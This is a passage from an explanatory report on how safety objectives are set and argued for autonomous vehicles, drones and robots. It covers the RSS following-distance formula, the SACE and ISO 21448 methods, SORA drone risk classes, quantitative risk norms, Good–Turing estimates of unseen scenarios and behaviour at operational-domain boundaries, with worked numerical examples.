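d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

where:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
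- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_f is the most braking the front car is assumed to apply

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the required gap. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

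Take some illustrative inputs. Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerating at 2 m/s² until then. It brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The required gap is

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

Changing one input at a time shows how the objective depends on the road and on who responds:

| Illustrative case | Required gap |
|---|---|
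| Dry road, automated response in 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Wet road, rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Dry road, human response in 2.5 s | 109.4 m |

The wet-road figure assumes the front car can still brake at 8 m/s². If the water limited it to 6 m/s², the gap would fall to 50.4 metres, but the developers would need evidence about other cars' brakes and tyres before using the shorter gap.

The human figure is so large partly because the formula includes acceleration for the full 2.5 seconds. If the car held its speed, the required gap would be 75 metres. If the car held its speed and the driver then braked as hard as the car in front, the required gap would still be 50 metres. Following at 40.4 metres therefore leaves too little room for a supervisor who takes 2.5 seconds to respond. That person could not count as a backup for this emergency in the safety argument, even if the car's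 camera confirmed that they were watching the road.

#### What the proof covers

In RSS, a gap shorter than *d* is "dangerous", and the car must then make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything within the assumed acceleration. After that it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is dangerous. Every dangerous period begins when the gap stops being safe, and the formula guarantees that there is still just enough room at that moment. The car therefore gets through each dangerous period without hitting the car in front.

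The car can do this calculation separately for each neighbour and obey the strictest limit. A nearby car in the next lane need not trigger braking, because a situation counts as dangerous only if the gaps ahead and to the side are both too small, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also uses the model as a test case for formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a system's behaviour.

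The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case a car following at 40.4 metres hits it at about 23 km/h. Developers could avoid this by assuming the front car might stop instantly, which would require a gap of 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally with gaps that long.

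Choosing the formula's inputs therefore means judging what is safe enough. Anyone who chooses 8 m/s² accepts some collisions with cars that brake harder, and the number depends on how often drivers brake that hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, and Mobileye repeated the request in the British consultation. The two law commissions did not think a digital highway code could give precise values for every situation, but they proposed a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to self-driving cars. Some respondents suggested that the forum could specify the worst-case assumptions.

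The safety goal in RSS is that the car never causes an accident, since a car cannot always prevent other drivers from hitting it. This is close to the "fault accident" standard that only five respondents preferred. Mobileye told the commissions that beating the average human driver was a good and realistic goal, although its researchers had argued in 2017 that society would probably want a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers.

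#### One distance or several?

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) accepts the physics behind RSS but questions whether a car will have the right values for the formula. The safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on a flat, dry road, and few people would want to ride in a car that always assumed the worst case. The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small, strictly bounded regions, called micro-ODDs, and proving the car safe in each.

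In the worked example, dry and wet roads would be separate regions with gaps of 40.4 and 58.8 metres. The car then has to detect which region it is in. If it drives from a dry stretch onto a wet one with a gap of 40.4 metres, it is 18.4 metres too close, even though it followed the rule for the dry road. This adds a requirement that its sensors detect the wet road early enough for the car to widen the gap before reaching it.

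### Passing the objective down

Engineers have to divide an objective such as a car's following distance into requirements for the parts that will achieve it, and SACE has them do this in tiers. Tier 0 is the whole car. In one of its examples, the next tier consists of sensing, control and actuation (the parts that move the car). Control then divides into perception, decision and planning, and perception divides again.

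A first division of the 40.4-metre objective might look like this, with invented time limits that add up to the response time of 0.5 seconds:

| Subsystem | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Measure the gap and both speeds, and report braking ahead within 0.2 s |
| Control | Order the brakes on within 0.1 s, and never order acceleration above 2 m/s² |
| Actuation | Reach at least 4 m/s² of braking within 0.2 s on a dry road |

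Suppose the supplier's brakes need 0.3 seconds. That raises the total response time to 0.6 seconds and the required gap to 43.5 metres. The engineers can buy faster brakes, save a tenth of a second elsewhere or make the car follow at a greater distance. Whichever they choose, Hawkins and colleagues require them to keep the brake requirement linked to the original objective, so that if one changes later, they know to check the other.

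The engineers must also allow for measurement errors. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the car will calculate a gap of 40.4 metres when it needs 42.8, and will follow too closely. The engineers could specify more accurate sensors or add a margin to the gap.

Hawkins and colleagues want an explanation of why the lower-level requirements are sufficient to meet a high-level objective, not just a link between them. For the following distance, the formula and the sum of the response times provide much of that explanation. It would be harder to explain why a set of requirements for cameras and software is enough to make a car "considerate" to cyclists, and those requirements could miss some of what people mean by the word.

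The engineers must support each requirement with evidence, divide it further at the next tier, or do both. If a requirement applies to a component that uses machine learning, they can continue with AMLAS, York's method for such components.

The engineers also have to look for hazards that the design itself introduces. In one SACE example, a shuttle judges its distance from the footpath using cameras that turn out to work badly in strong, low sunlight. Nobody could have found this problem before choosing the cameras. SACE adapts the HAZOP guidewords to help with such searches. For a perception system, "more" might mean that it detects two objects where there is one. An additional guideword, "erroneous but credible", covers errors such as a reading of 50 metres when the real gap is 35. The engineers can respond by changing the design, restricting the operation or adding safety requirements.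 After a design change, they repeat the analysis.

### A life cycle for the argument

SACE covers developers' work before a system enters service. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, propose a life cycle that continues afterwards. They call it "requirement-based", but its six requirements apply to the process of building the safety argument, not to the vehicle. They include developing the argument along with the design and continuing to monitor and update it after deployment.

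The life cycle has three phases:

1. In baselining, the developers choose a general argument framework that could suit many vehicles.
2. In evolution, they adapt it to their own vehicle by filling in placeholders, removing irrelevant parts and adding missing ones.
3. In continuous maintenance, they use data from vehicles in service to check whether the argument still holds.

Loba and colleagues illustrate this with automated trucks that are not allowed to drive in heavy snow. Their framework already included claims that a truck would measure the conditions correctly and detect when it had left its ODD, but it lacked a claim that the truck would then respond, so they added one. They acknowledge that such a gap points to a fault in the framework, which the developers should also fix for future projects.

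SACE also uses reusable argument patterns, and developers are meant to repeat its stages as the design changes. The main difference before deployment is that SACE provides a way to find hazardous decisions and turn them into objectives, while Loba and colleagues explain how to manage an argument once it has content. A developer could not use their life cycle to identify a chair in a corridor as a hazard or to calculate a following distance. A developer could use SACE to derive the objectives and the life cycle to maintain the argument for them. Neither publication demonstrates its method on a complete vehicle.

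Maintenance would be valuable for the following distance because that distance depends heavily on how other people brake. Loba and colleagues use safety performance indicators, measurements linked to specific claims in the argument. A suitable indicator here would be the share of emergency stops in which the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s². If cars in service recorded too high a share, the developers could raise the assumed braking to 10 m/s² and the gap to 45.4 metres.

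Loba and colleagues also allow developers to recalibrate an indicator's threshold after a violation, particularly early in commercial service, when the first thresholds may be poor guesses. That is reasonable if they have learned that the original threshold was wrong. But if they relax it only because their cars keep exceeding it, the indicator no longer tests the claim.

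## Can a set of safety objectives be shown to be complete?

Safety objectives derived from listed scenarios may miss something dangerous, even after a search as systematic as the one in York's guidance, because nobody can list everything a system might encounter. The office robot, for example, has an objective about chairs because someone thought it might encounter one.

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) follows the car industry and calls a set of safety objectives "complete" if a car that meets all of them is safe. Engineers can argue that a set is complete for a conventional function such as braking, because drivers expect only a few things from their brakes. A self-driving car has to "drive safely from point A to B", and Warg and colleagues consider the number of relevant situations virtually infinite unless the car's scope is very limited.

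The list also depends on the car's design. Suppose developers program the car to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable. It will then drive so that it rarely needs to brake much harder than 4 m/s². If the developers had first estimated how often cars need to brake that hard, their design would have made the estimate wrong. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) likewise notes that how often a car meets a class of scenarios necessarily depends on the system driving it.

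### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a car industry standard for dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", meaning that either the specification leaves something out or the sensors or software do not perform well enough. An insufficiency causes trouble only under a triggering condition. For example, if a shuttle's cameras work badly in low sunlight, the weakness is always present but matters only when the sun is low. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software faults.

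ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. These are some invented examples for the shuttle:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: A van is parked at the kerb, and tests show that the shuttle passes it safely. | Area 2: Low sun hides pedestrians from the cameras, and the developers know it. |
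| **Unknown** | Area 4: A marching band crosses the road. Nobody expected one, but the shuttle stops. | Area 3: Low sun hides pedestrians from the cameras, and nobody has noticed. |

The low-sun scenario appears twice because discovering it moves it from area 3 to area 2. If the developers then fit better cameras, it moves to area 1. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

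*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A smaller area 3 therefore does not necessarily mean a much safer car. A thousand hazardous scenarios that each occur once in 100 million km together occur once every 100,000 km. A single scenario that occurs every 10,000 km is ten times as frequent as all of them combined.

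Developers therefore have to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, rather than remove every scenario from area 3. The criterion could be a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which they might take from traffic statistics. They can evaluate the risk of known scenarios directly, but they need statistical testing for unknown ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they must also monitor cars in service, for example to check whether their risk estimate at release was accurate.

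This is a more realistic aim than a complete list, but developers still face the difficult problem of how to set objectives for scenarios that nobody has described, or measure their risk.

### A shared list for drones

One answer is to give every developer or operator the same list of objectives, so that nobody has to rely on one team's imagination. Drone regulators do this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current version, 2.5, appeared in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted it in September 2025 in its *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). In Finland, Traficom has accepted only this version for new applications since 31 March 2026.

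SORA starts with targets meant to make drones no more dangerous to outsiders than crewed aircraft. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep apart by watching for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

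The ground target limits how often the operator may lose control of the drone:

allowed losses of control per hour = allowed deaths per hour ÷ expected deaths per loss of control

If one loss of control in 100 killed somebody, the operator could lose control no more than 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once every 10,000 hours. Operators normally look up a ground risk class and an air risk class in EASA's tables instead of doing this calculation. The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. At a higher SAIL, the operator must lose control less often and provide stronger evidence.

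#### One flight, step by step

Suppose a company wants to fly spare parts between farms. Its drone is 2.5 metres across and has a maximum speed of 30 m/s. It flies beyond the pilot's sight, below 120 metres, in uncontrolled airspace away from any airfield. The most densely populated part of the route has 40 people per square kilometre.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Ground risk | The drone's size and speed and the population density give class 4. |
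| Measures that reduce ground risk | The company claims none, so the class stays at 4. |
| Air risk | Low flight over the countryside in uncontrolled airspace gives class b, on a scale from a to d. |
| Avoiding other aircraft | The requirement is low. A rapid descent may be enough, if the drone detects the aircraft in time. |
| SAIL | Ground class 4 and air class b give SAIL III. |
| Containment | The company must check the population up to 5.4 km away, the distance the drone could fly in three minutes. Low containment is enough if the average is below 50,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within 1 km. |
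| Safety objectives | The company looks up the required strength of each of the 17 objectives for SAIL III. |

EASA calls the required strength "robustness". It depends on how much a measure reduces the risk and how certain the evidence is, and the lower of the two sets the level. At low assurance, the operator only has to declare that it has met the objective, while at high assurance the authority or a body it designates verifies this. SAIL III requires high robustness for one objective, medium for nine and low for six. The operator does not have to show the authority that it meets the remaining objective, which is about designing components to an airworthiness standard.

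The high-robustness objective is for operational procedures. Medium robustness applies to maintenance, crew training and the drone's ability to fly in bad weather, among others. Low robustness is enough for the radio link and for recovery from human error.

A single input can change the result a lot. If a village with 300 people per square kilometre lies under the route or within the safety buffer around it, the ground risk class rises to 5 and the flight moves up to SAIL IV. The drone's design then needs a verification report from EASA, whereas at SAIL III the authority may accept a statement from the designer.

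The company could instead claim credit for shelter, if most people under the route are indoors and the drone is not expected to break through a roof. This would lower the ground class to 3 and the flight to SAIL II. Only one objective would then require medium robustness and ten would require low, and the company would not have to show compliance with the other six. Those six include the ability to fly in bad weather, although EASA encourages operators to consider them anyway. However, low containment would be enough only if the surrounding area averaged fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The credit would also be hard to justify at harvest time, when many of the people under the route would be working in the fields.

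Flights like this are common enough that JARUS has done some of the risk assessment in advance. According to Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS updates predefined risk assessments and BASIC operations manual*, one of these assessments covers drones up to 3 metres across, with speeds up to 35 m/s, that fly beyond the pilot's sight in uncontrolled airspace over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre.

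#### What the 17 objectives leave out

Most of the 17 items that EASA calls "operational safety objectives" are assurance objectives in the sense used here, because they concern what people must do or show, such as having a competent operator, maintaining the drone and training its crew. A few, such as automatically protecting the drone from a pilot's mistaken commands, are closer to safety objectives. The containment requirement is also close to one, because it limits where the drone may go after something fails.

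SORA can be called complete at one level, because it classes every operation as either in control or out of control. The out-of-control state covers any situation "whose outcome highly relies on providence", including ones that nobody anticipated. The list of 17 ways to keep the operation in control is not guaranteed to be complete. EASA says the list reflects the experience of many experts and is a "solid starting point", and warns operators against using SORA as a checklist.

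That experience comes largely from drones with human pilots. Three of the objectives concern the remote crew's training, coordination and fitness, and three more concern human error or the pilot's controls. None of the objectives specifically addresses a drone that uses a learned model to choose where to land. The general objective on system safety could cover this. Operators at SAIL II do not normally have to show that they meet that objective, but EASA provides further guidance on it for novel or complex designs at that level.

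SORA also covers only some kinds of harm. It considers deaths among people not involved in the flight, whether on the ground or in other aircraft. It leaves out security, privacy and damage to critical infrastructure, and JARUS has postponed addressing the risk of two drones colliding until a later revision. An operator who meets every objective has therefore not shown that the flight is safe in these other respects.

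### A shared list for any autonomous system

The Safety-Critical Systems Club has a broader list, SCSC-153, for autonomous systems in any industry, especially those that use machine learning. It groups the objectives into three levels:

| Level | Example in a self-driving car | What the objectives concern |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Planning a route | Preventing faults in the training data, algorithm, software and computer hardware |
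| Architecture | Checking that the planned route makes sense | Tolerating faults when computations become part of a larger system |
| Platform | The whole car | What the car should and should not do, and its effects on people and surroundings |

Nearly all of these are assurance objectives, like the platform-level one about defining acceptably safe behaviour. An architecture objective, "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", is closer to a statement of behaviour, but it concerns how the system works internally. A car could tolerate a camera image unlike those it was trained on and still hit somebody for another reason, so its developers would need a separate safety objective for the whole car.

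The list has changed as people have used it. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) wrote the first edition, in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. It had objectives only at computation level, and they considered these necessary but not sufficient. The 2020 edition added the other two levels. In 2022, after trying the objectives on several projects, SCSC reworded one at platform level and found that this made another unnecessary. It still did not consider the list "proven through use". A fourth version followed in 2024.

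*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SASWG, 2024) records that the working group also looked for omissions by comparing its list with other guidance, including AMLAS (York's method for machine learning) and UL 4600 (a safety standard for autonomous products). Where something was missing from its own list, the group had to justify leaving it out. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal a problem that none of the documents covers.

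A developer given a list of assurance objectives must still work out what safe behaviour includes. It is easier for a reviewer to establish that the developer has defined safe behaviour than that the definition covers everything.

### Classifying harms instead of scenarios

Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated driving, propose starting from the harm that could result. Society or the developer first limits how often each level of harm may occur, and these limits form the quantitative risk norm. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types and give each type a maximum frequency, so that the totals stay within the norm.

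The numbers in this example are invented, except that Warg and colleagues use the same 70:30 split of injuries in an illustration of their own. All figures are incidents per 100 million hours of driving:

| Incident type | Maximum | Light injury | Worse injury, not fatal | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 20 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
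| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at over 70 km/h | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Any other incident that injures somebody | 25 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **146** | **96** | **46.7** | **3.3** |
| **Norm** | | **100** | **50** | **4** |

Suppose someone in a carnival costume steps out from behind a float and the car hits them at 30 km/h. The collision belongs in the second row, even though nobody had listed this scenario. Every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist has an impact speed, every speed falls into exactly one of the first three rows, and the fourth row covers all other injuries. The engineers' definitions therefore cover every injury, so a new scenario never needs a new row.

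For each level of harm *j*, the frequencies from all *n* incident types must add up to less than the norm:

f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … + f(j, n) < F(j)

Here f(j, k) is how often incidents of type *k* cause harm at level *j*, and F(j) is the most that the norm allows. If a total is too high, the engineers have to lower the maximum for at least one incident type that contributes to it, which makes the car harder to build.

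Each row becomes a safety objective, such as keeping low-speed collisions (under 10 km/h) with pedestrians and cyclists below 100 per 100 million hours. Unlike most items in SORA and SCSC-153, these objectives describe how the whole car must perform. The norm can also include events that injure nobody. Warg and colleagues give the example of passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h.

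#### The work that moves to verification

The classes are easy to make exhaustive but harder to make useful. "Somebody is hurt" and "nobody is hurt" would cover every outcome but give an engineer almost no guidance. Warg and colleagues therefore require that each type help engineers write more detailed requirements and that its contribution to each level of harm can be shown. The catch-all row in the example does neither well, so a real project would have to divide it further.

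The objectives also don't specify how far the car must stay behind a lorry. Engineers must work that out later, when they design a car that can meet the limits. Warg and colleagues accept that this will probably require analysis of scenarios and failures. They would treat a model like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which gives a formula for the following distance, as a possible part of the solution, but they object that the model itself does not account for how often incidents occur or how severe they are.

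*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) shows how demanding the limits become. It divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the average time that the norm allows between collisions. In the example, the car may hit a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h once every 5 million hours. If one gets in its way every 5 hours, the highest acceptable probability of such a collision is

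5 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.000001 per encounter

To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the developers would need about 3 million representative encounters without such a collision. Simulation and analysis could reduce the amount of driving, but the developers would then need to know which encounters to simulate. Even with a complete set of objectives, they would still have to look for missing scenarios to gather evidence that the objectives are met.

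The risk norm is still an improvement on a conventional list. If the developers of a conventional list overlook the carnival, the car might meet every objective and still hit the person in the costume. The risk norm does not prevent the first such collision, but the collision counts against an objective that was there from the start, so the developers cannot treat it as outside their safety case.

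Warg and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Incidents that do not involve the automated car directly, as when it causes two other cars to collide, may be harder to define. They also assume, but have not shown, that engineers can treat an incident with several parties as a sum of incidents between pairs. Totals can hide unfairness, since a norm that allows very few deaths would hardly be acceptable if all the dead were children. Some people will also object to stating openly how many people a car may kill per hour of driving. Warg and colleagues reply that existing standards accept such risks too, but less visibly.

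In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose that the car itself compare its current risk with the norm and adjust its driving. The car would use statistical models of how other road users behave and of risks it cannot see. This could make it slow down beside a row of parked vans before anyone steps out. The method would help less with behaviour missing from the models.

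### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how often a car will meet something new without knowing what it will be. Suppose they have recorded 200,000 encounters with pedestrians and cyclists and sorted them into types, and that 50 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is

50 ÷ 200,000 = 0.00025

or one in 4,000. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the method came out of the attempt to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

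It works because an encounter whose type appears only once in the record would have been new if it had come last. This is true of 50 of the 200,000 encounters.

The calculation extends to types that are known but rare. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that Good and Turing also estimated the total probability of everything seen exactly *k* times. The estimate is roughly

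(k + 1) × (number of types seen k + 1 times) ÷ (number of encounters)

If 30 types occurred twice, the probability that the next encounter belongs to a type seen only once is about 2 × 30 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0003. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions for which it has too little data. If each type needs at least two examples, the probability of meeting a type with too few would be 0.00025 + 0.0003 = 0.00055. The developers could collect more data on those types or make the system decline to decide when it meets one.

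#### Using the estimate

The estimate helps to connect the unknown scenarios with the risk norm. Let M be the probability of meeting a new type, and let *k* and *u* be the probabilities of a collision in a known and an unknown type of encounter. The overall probability of a collision is then

(1 − M) × k + M × u

The norm in the earlier example allows 0.000001 per encounter. Even if the car handled every known type perfectly, *u* could be at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.00025 = 0.004, or one collision at 10 to 70 km/h per 250 unfamiliar encounters. The developers would need evidence that the car responds cautiously to things it does not recognise, which is close to SCSC's objective about inputs that differ from the training data.

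Many new types will be harmless, so the estimate is higher than the probability of meeting a new dangerous one. *NOVA* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, where the estimate includes invalid candidates and so gives an upper bound for the valid ones. But developers cannot tell from the estimate how many types are missing or how dangerous they are. A total of 0.00025 could come from 100 types that each occur once in 400,000 encounters, or from 10,000 types that each occur once in 40 million.

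The estimate is also uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of encounters. For 200,000 encounters, that is a typical error of about 0.0017, roughly seven times the estimate. That worst case assumes a very unfavourable mix of types, which would produce far more than 50 single sightings. If the count of 50 varied only by chance, by about 14 in either direction, the estimate would range from 0.00018 to 0.00032.

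#### When the estimate fails

The method assumes that encounters are independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities. Recorded traffic can easily violate independence. If five test cars drive past the same carnival, the dragon costume appears in the record five times and no longer counts as a single sighting, although the developers have seen only one carnival. If every rare event were recorded several times in this way, the estimate would be zero, however many other rare events remained unseen.

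The estimate also depends on how the developers define a type. If they treat every encounter as unique, all 200,000 types occur once and the estimate is 1. If they merge all pedestrians in unusual clothing into one type, the number of types seen only once might fall from 50 to 5 and the estimate to 0.000025, even though the car met the same encounters. They should therefore define the types before they count, and put encounters that the car may need to handle differently into different types. They cannot count encounters that the car's sensors missed unless they have another record to compare with the car's.

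A changing environment causes the most serious problem. Suppose a company starts renting out electric scooters in a city that had none, and scooters soon account for one in 100 encounters. The probability of meeting a type that is missing from the old record is then at least 0.01, or 40 times the estimate. More data from before the scooters arrived would only make the developers more confident in the wrong number. Snow could have the same effect on a record made in summer, and so could a software update that sends the car down different streets.

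Developers can reduce this problem by keeping separate records for different seasons and places. They cannot record future changes, but they can watch for them. If the estimate of 0.00025 still holds, about five of the next 20,000 encounters should be of types missing from the record. Fifty would be strong evidence that something had changed, but by then the car would already have had to deal with all 50.

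## What must the system do at the boundary of its envelope and outside it?

An agricultural robot may be safe in rain but unsafe in snow. On a cold day, heavy rain can turn to sleet and then to snow while the robot is in the middle of a field. If the safety argument covers only rain, it stops applying while the robot is still moving. Hawkins and colleagues give this example and another in which an accident closes a motorway and the diversion sends a self-driving car onto minor roads outside its scope. Even a flawless safety argument for operation inside the envelope would not cover either situation.

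York's SACE guidance divides its claim about operation outside the envelope into three parts. The system must recognise that it is leaving the envelope, stay safe as it crosses the boundary, and follow a strategy that keeps it safe outside. Developers describe the conditions the system is likely to meet outside the envelope and look for hazards in them. For example, if a storm blows a drone out to sea, its usual landing procedure may no longer be appropriate. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine.

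### Preventing an exit

Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, set a stricter aim. They want the safety case to ensure that a car will not leave its operational design domain (ODD) at all, and they offer four general strategies. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish project behind that work, summarises them. The examples here are invented for the airport shuttle:

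| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Build the limit into the system | The shuttle cannot go faster than 30 km/h. |
| Check before handing over control | The shuttle does not set off if the forecast includes snow. |
| Define the condition in advance | The shuttle's fixed route has no roundabouts. |
| Measure the condition during the trip | Sensors measure the rainfall. |

The right strategy depends on how quickly a condition can change. A developer who relies on a map to keep a car on the motorway assumes the route won't change, but an accident can change it within minutes. Checking the weather forecast works for a ten-minute shuttle trip but less well for a robot that spends all day in a field.

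Measurement works best if it gives warning before the system leaves its ODD. Warg describes a truck that drives itself on a highway and constantly checks that it is inside its ODD and will remain there. If it detects that the ODD is about to end, it starts handing control back to the driver. Drivers can take more than half a minute to steer steadily after a handover, so detecting a diversion only at the slip road would be too late.

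Osborne and Hawkins consider it inevitable that autonomous systems will sometimes leave their operational domain model (ODM), York's description of the surroundings. SACE's example of a flash flood supports this view, because the water can reach a car before the car can avoid it. The four strategies can make exits rarer, but developers still need a plan for those that remain.

### Recognising the boundary

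SACE requires developers to consider four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, they look for errors of timing, accuracy and "hysteresis", which here means how long the system holds on to its last judgement. The farm robot could make all of these errors:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Too early | It stops work in light rain because snow is possible later. |
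| Too late | It recognises the snow after its wheels have started to slip. |
| Mistaken | It takes blossom blowing past its camera for snow. |
| Missed | It takes wet snow for rain. |
| Held too long | It stays parked after the snow has melted. |
| Held too briefly | It starts work again during a short lull. |

An envelope may also have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues describe software that detects tumours in images of patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, the age ranges in its training data. A check that the patient is between 40 and 85 would wrongly accept a 55-year-old.

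Conditions can also interact to form one boundary. In another SACE example, a vehicle may drive in fog only in the daytime, with at least 10 metres of visibility and at less than 60 mph. These numbers would be a poor choice for a real car, because at just under 60 mph it would cover 10 metres in about 0.4 seconds and could not stop for anything that emerged from the fog.

#### Proxies and margins

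Sometimes a system cannot measure a condition directly and has to use a proxy. In one SACE example, the ODM sets a maximum rainfall intensity for a car. The car cannot measure rainfall intensity directly, but a rain sensor switches its windscreen wipers to rapid wiping at an intensity below this limit, so the developers treat rapid wiping as the boundary.

Suppose the limit is 10 mm of rain an hour and rapid wiping starts at 8 mm. The car then stops driving itself in rain that it could have handled, which is safe. But if the sensor deteriorates and rapid wiping starts at 12 mm, the car will keep driving itself in rain that the safety argument does not cover. Spray from a lorry could also trigger rapid wiping on a dry day and make the car stop driving itself unnecessarily.

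A margin does a similar job when the system can measure the condition, but not perfectly. SACE gives the example of a drone that may fly in winds of less than 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h. The drone uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. The 3 km/h in between has to cover errors and delays in the measurement. If the sensor reads 1 km/h too low, takes 5 seconds to produce a reading, and the wind is rising by 0.4 km/h each second, then the true wind is already

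12 + 1 + (5 × 0.4) = 15 km/h

when the drone registers 12. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly a margin can disappear. If the drone then takes 20 seconds to land and the wind keeps rising at the same rate, it will touch down in a wind of 23 km/h. The developers would need a larger margin or a faster landing.

The simpler limit also doesn't rule out strong gusts. To exceed 20 km/h, a gust has to be about two-thirds faster than a 12 km/h wind, but only one-third faster than a 15 km/h wind. The lower limit therefore helps, but the developers would need local wind records to show how much.

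### Moving between autonomous and manual operation

At any moment, a system is either operating autonomously or not, and is either inside or outside its ODM. This gives four states and twelve possible transitions between them, which SACE assesses one by one:

| From | To | SACE's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | Higher risk; should be temporary |
| Autonomous, inside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
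| Autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Lower risk; the system may actively seek this |
| Autonomous, outside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, inside | Normal |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, outside | Should never happen |
| Not autonomous, on one side | Not autonomous, on the other | Should be safe |

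The two transitions that should never happen are those in which a system starts to operate autonomously outside its ODM. For example, if a car cannot drive itself in snow, a driver already in a snowstorm should not be able to switch on self-driving. The software can prevent this only if it detects the snow. A camera that misclassifies snow as rain could therefore cause both a missed exit from the ODM and a forbidden start. A separate source of information, such as a thermometer, would make both less likely.

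SACE is too optimistic about handing over control outside the ODM. When the system starts inside the ODM, SACE counts a handover as safe only if it is timely, but it omits this condition when the system is already outside. A person handed the controls in the middle of a snowstorm needs at least as much time as one who takes over before the storm starts.

Repeatedly switching control between the system and people creates further problems. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. As the channel widens and narrows, the ship may repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back. It could keep control where the channel is too narrow, or give up control in a wide stretch when the crew is not ready. One solution is to choose a route with wider channels.

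Warg names three hazards that can arise during a handover, and all of them could affect this ship:

- **Mode confusion:** The crew and the automation disagree about who is in control, so perhaps nobody is steering.
- **Unfair transition:** One of them has to take control without being prepared and able to do so.
- **Stuck in transition:** The handover takes so long that it impairs the control of the vehicle.

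To find these hazards, the project's engineers list the steps in the exchange between person and machine and consider what would happen at each step if the person made a mistake, a component failed, or both. If the remaining risk is too high, they redesign the controls and displays. A ship might need a clear signal that the crew has accepted control, for instance, because an alarm shows only that the automation has requested help.

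### Low light, failed lights and a failed camera

Some boundaries depend on a combination of conditions that are harmless on their own. Osborne and Hawkins consider a robot that has to work at all light levels. A level of 11 lux or less is not necessarily a problem, because the robot can use artificial light or an infrared camera. But if both have failed at that light level, they consider the robot effectively blind. Its lidar might still work, but York's tests showed that the robot needed more than its lidar to detect static objects in the dark.

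The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the health of the camera and the lights that illuminate the area ahead. It has to monitor those lights as well as the light level because a sensor on the robot may not detect that the next stretch of corridor is dark.

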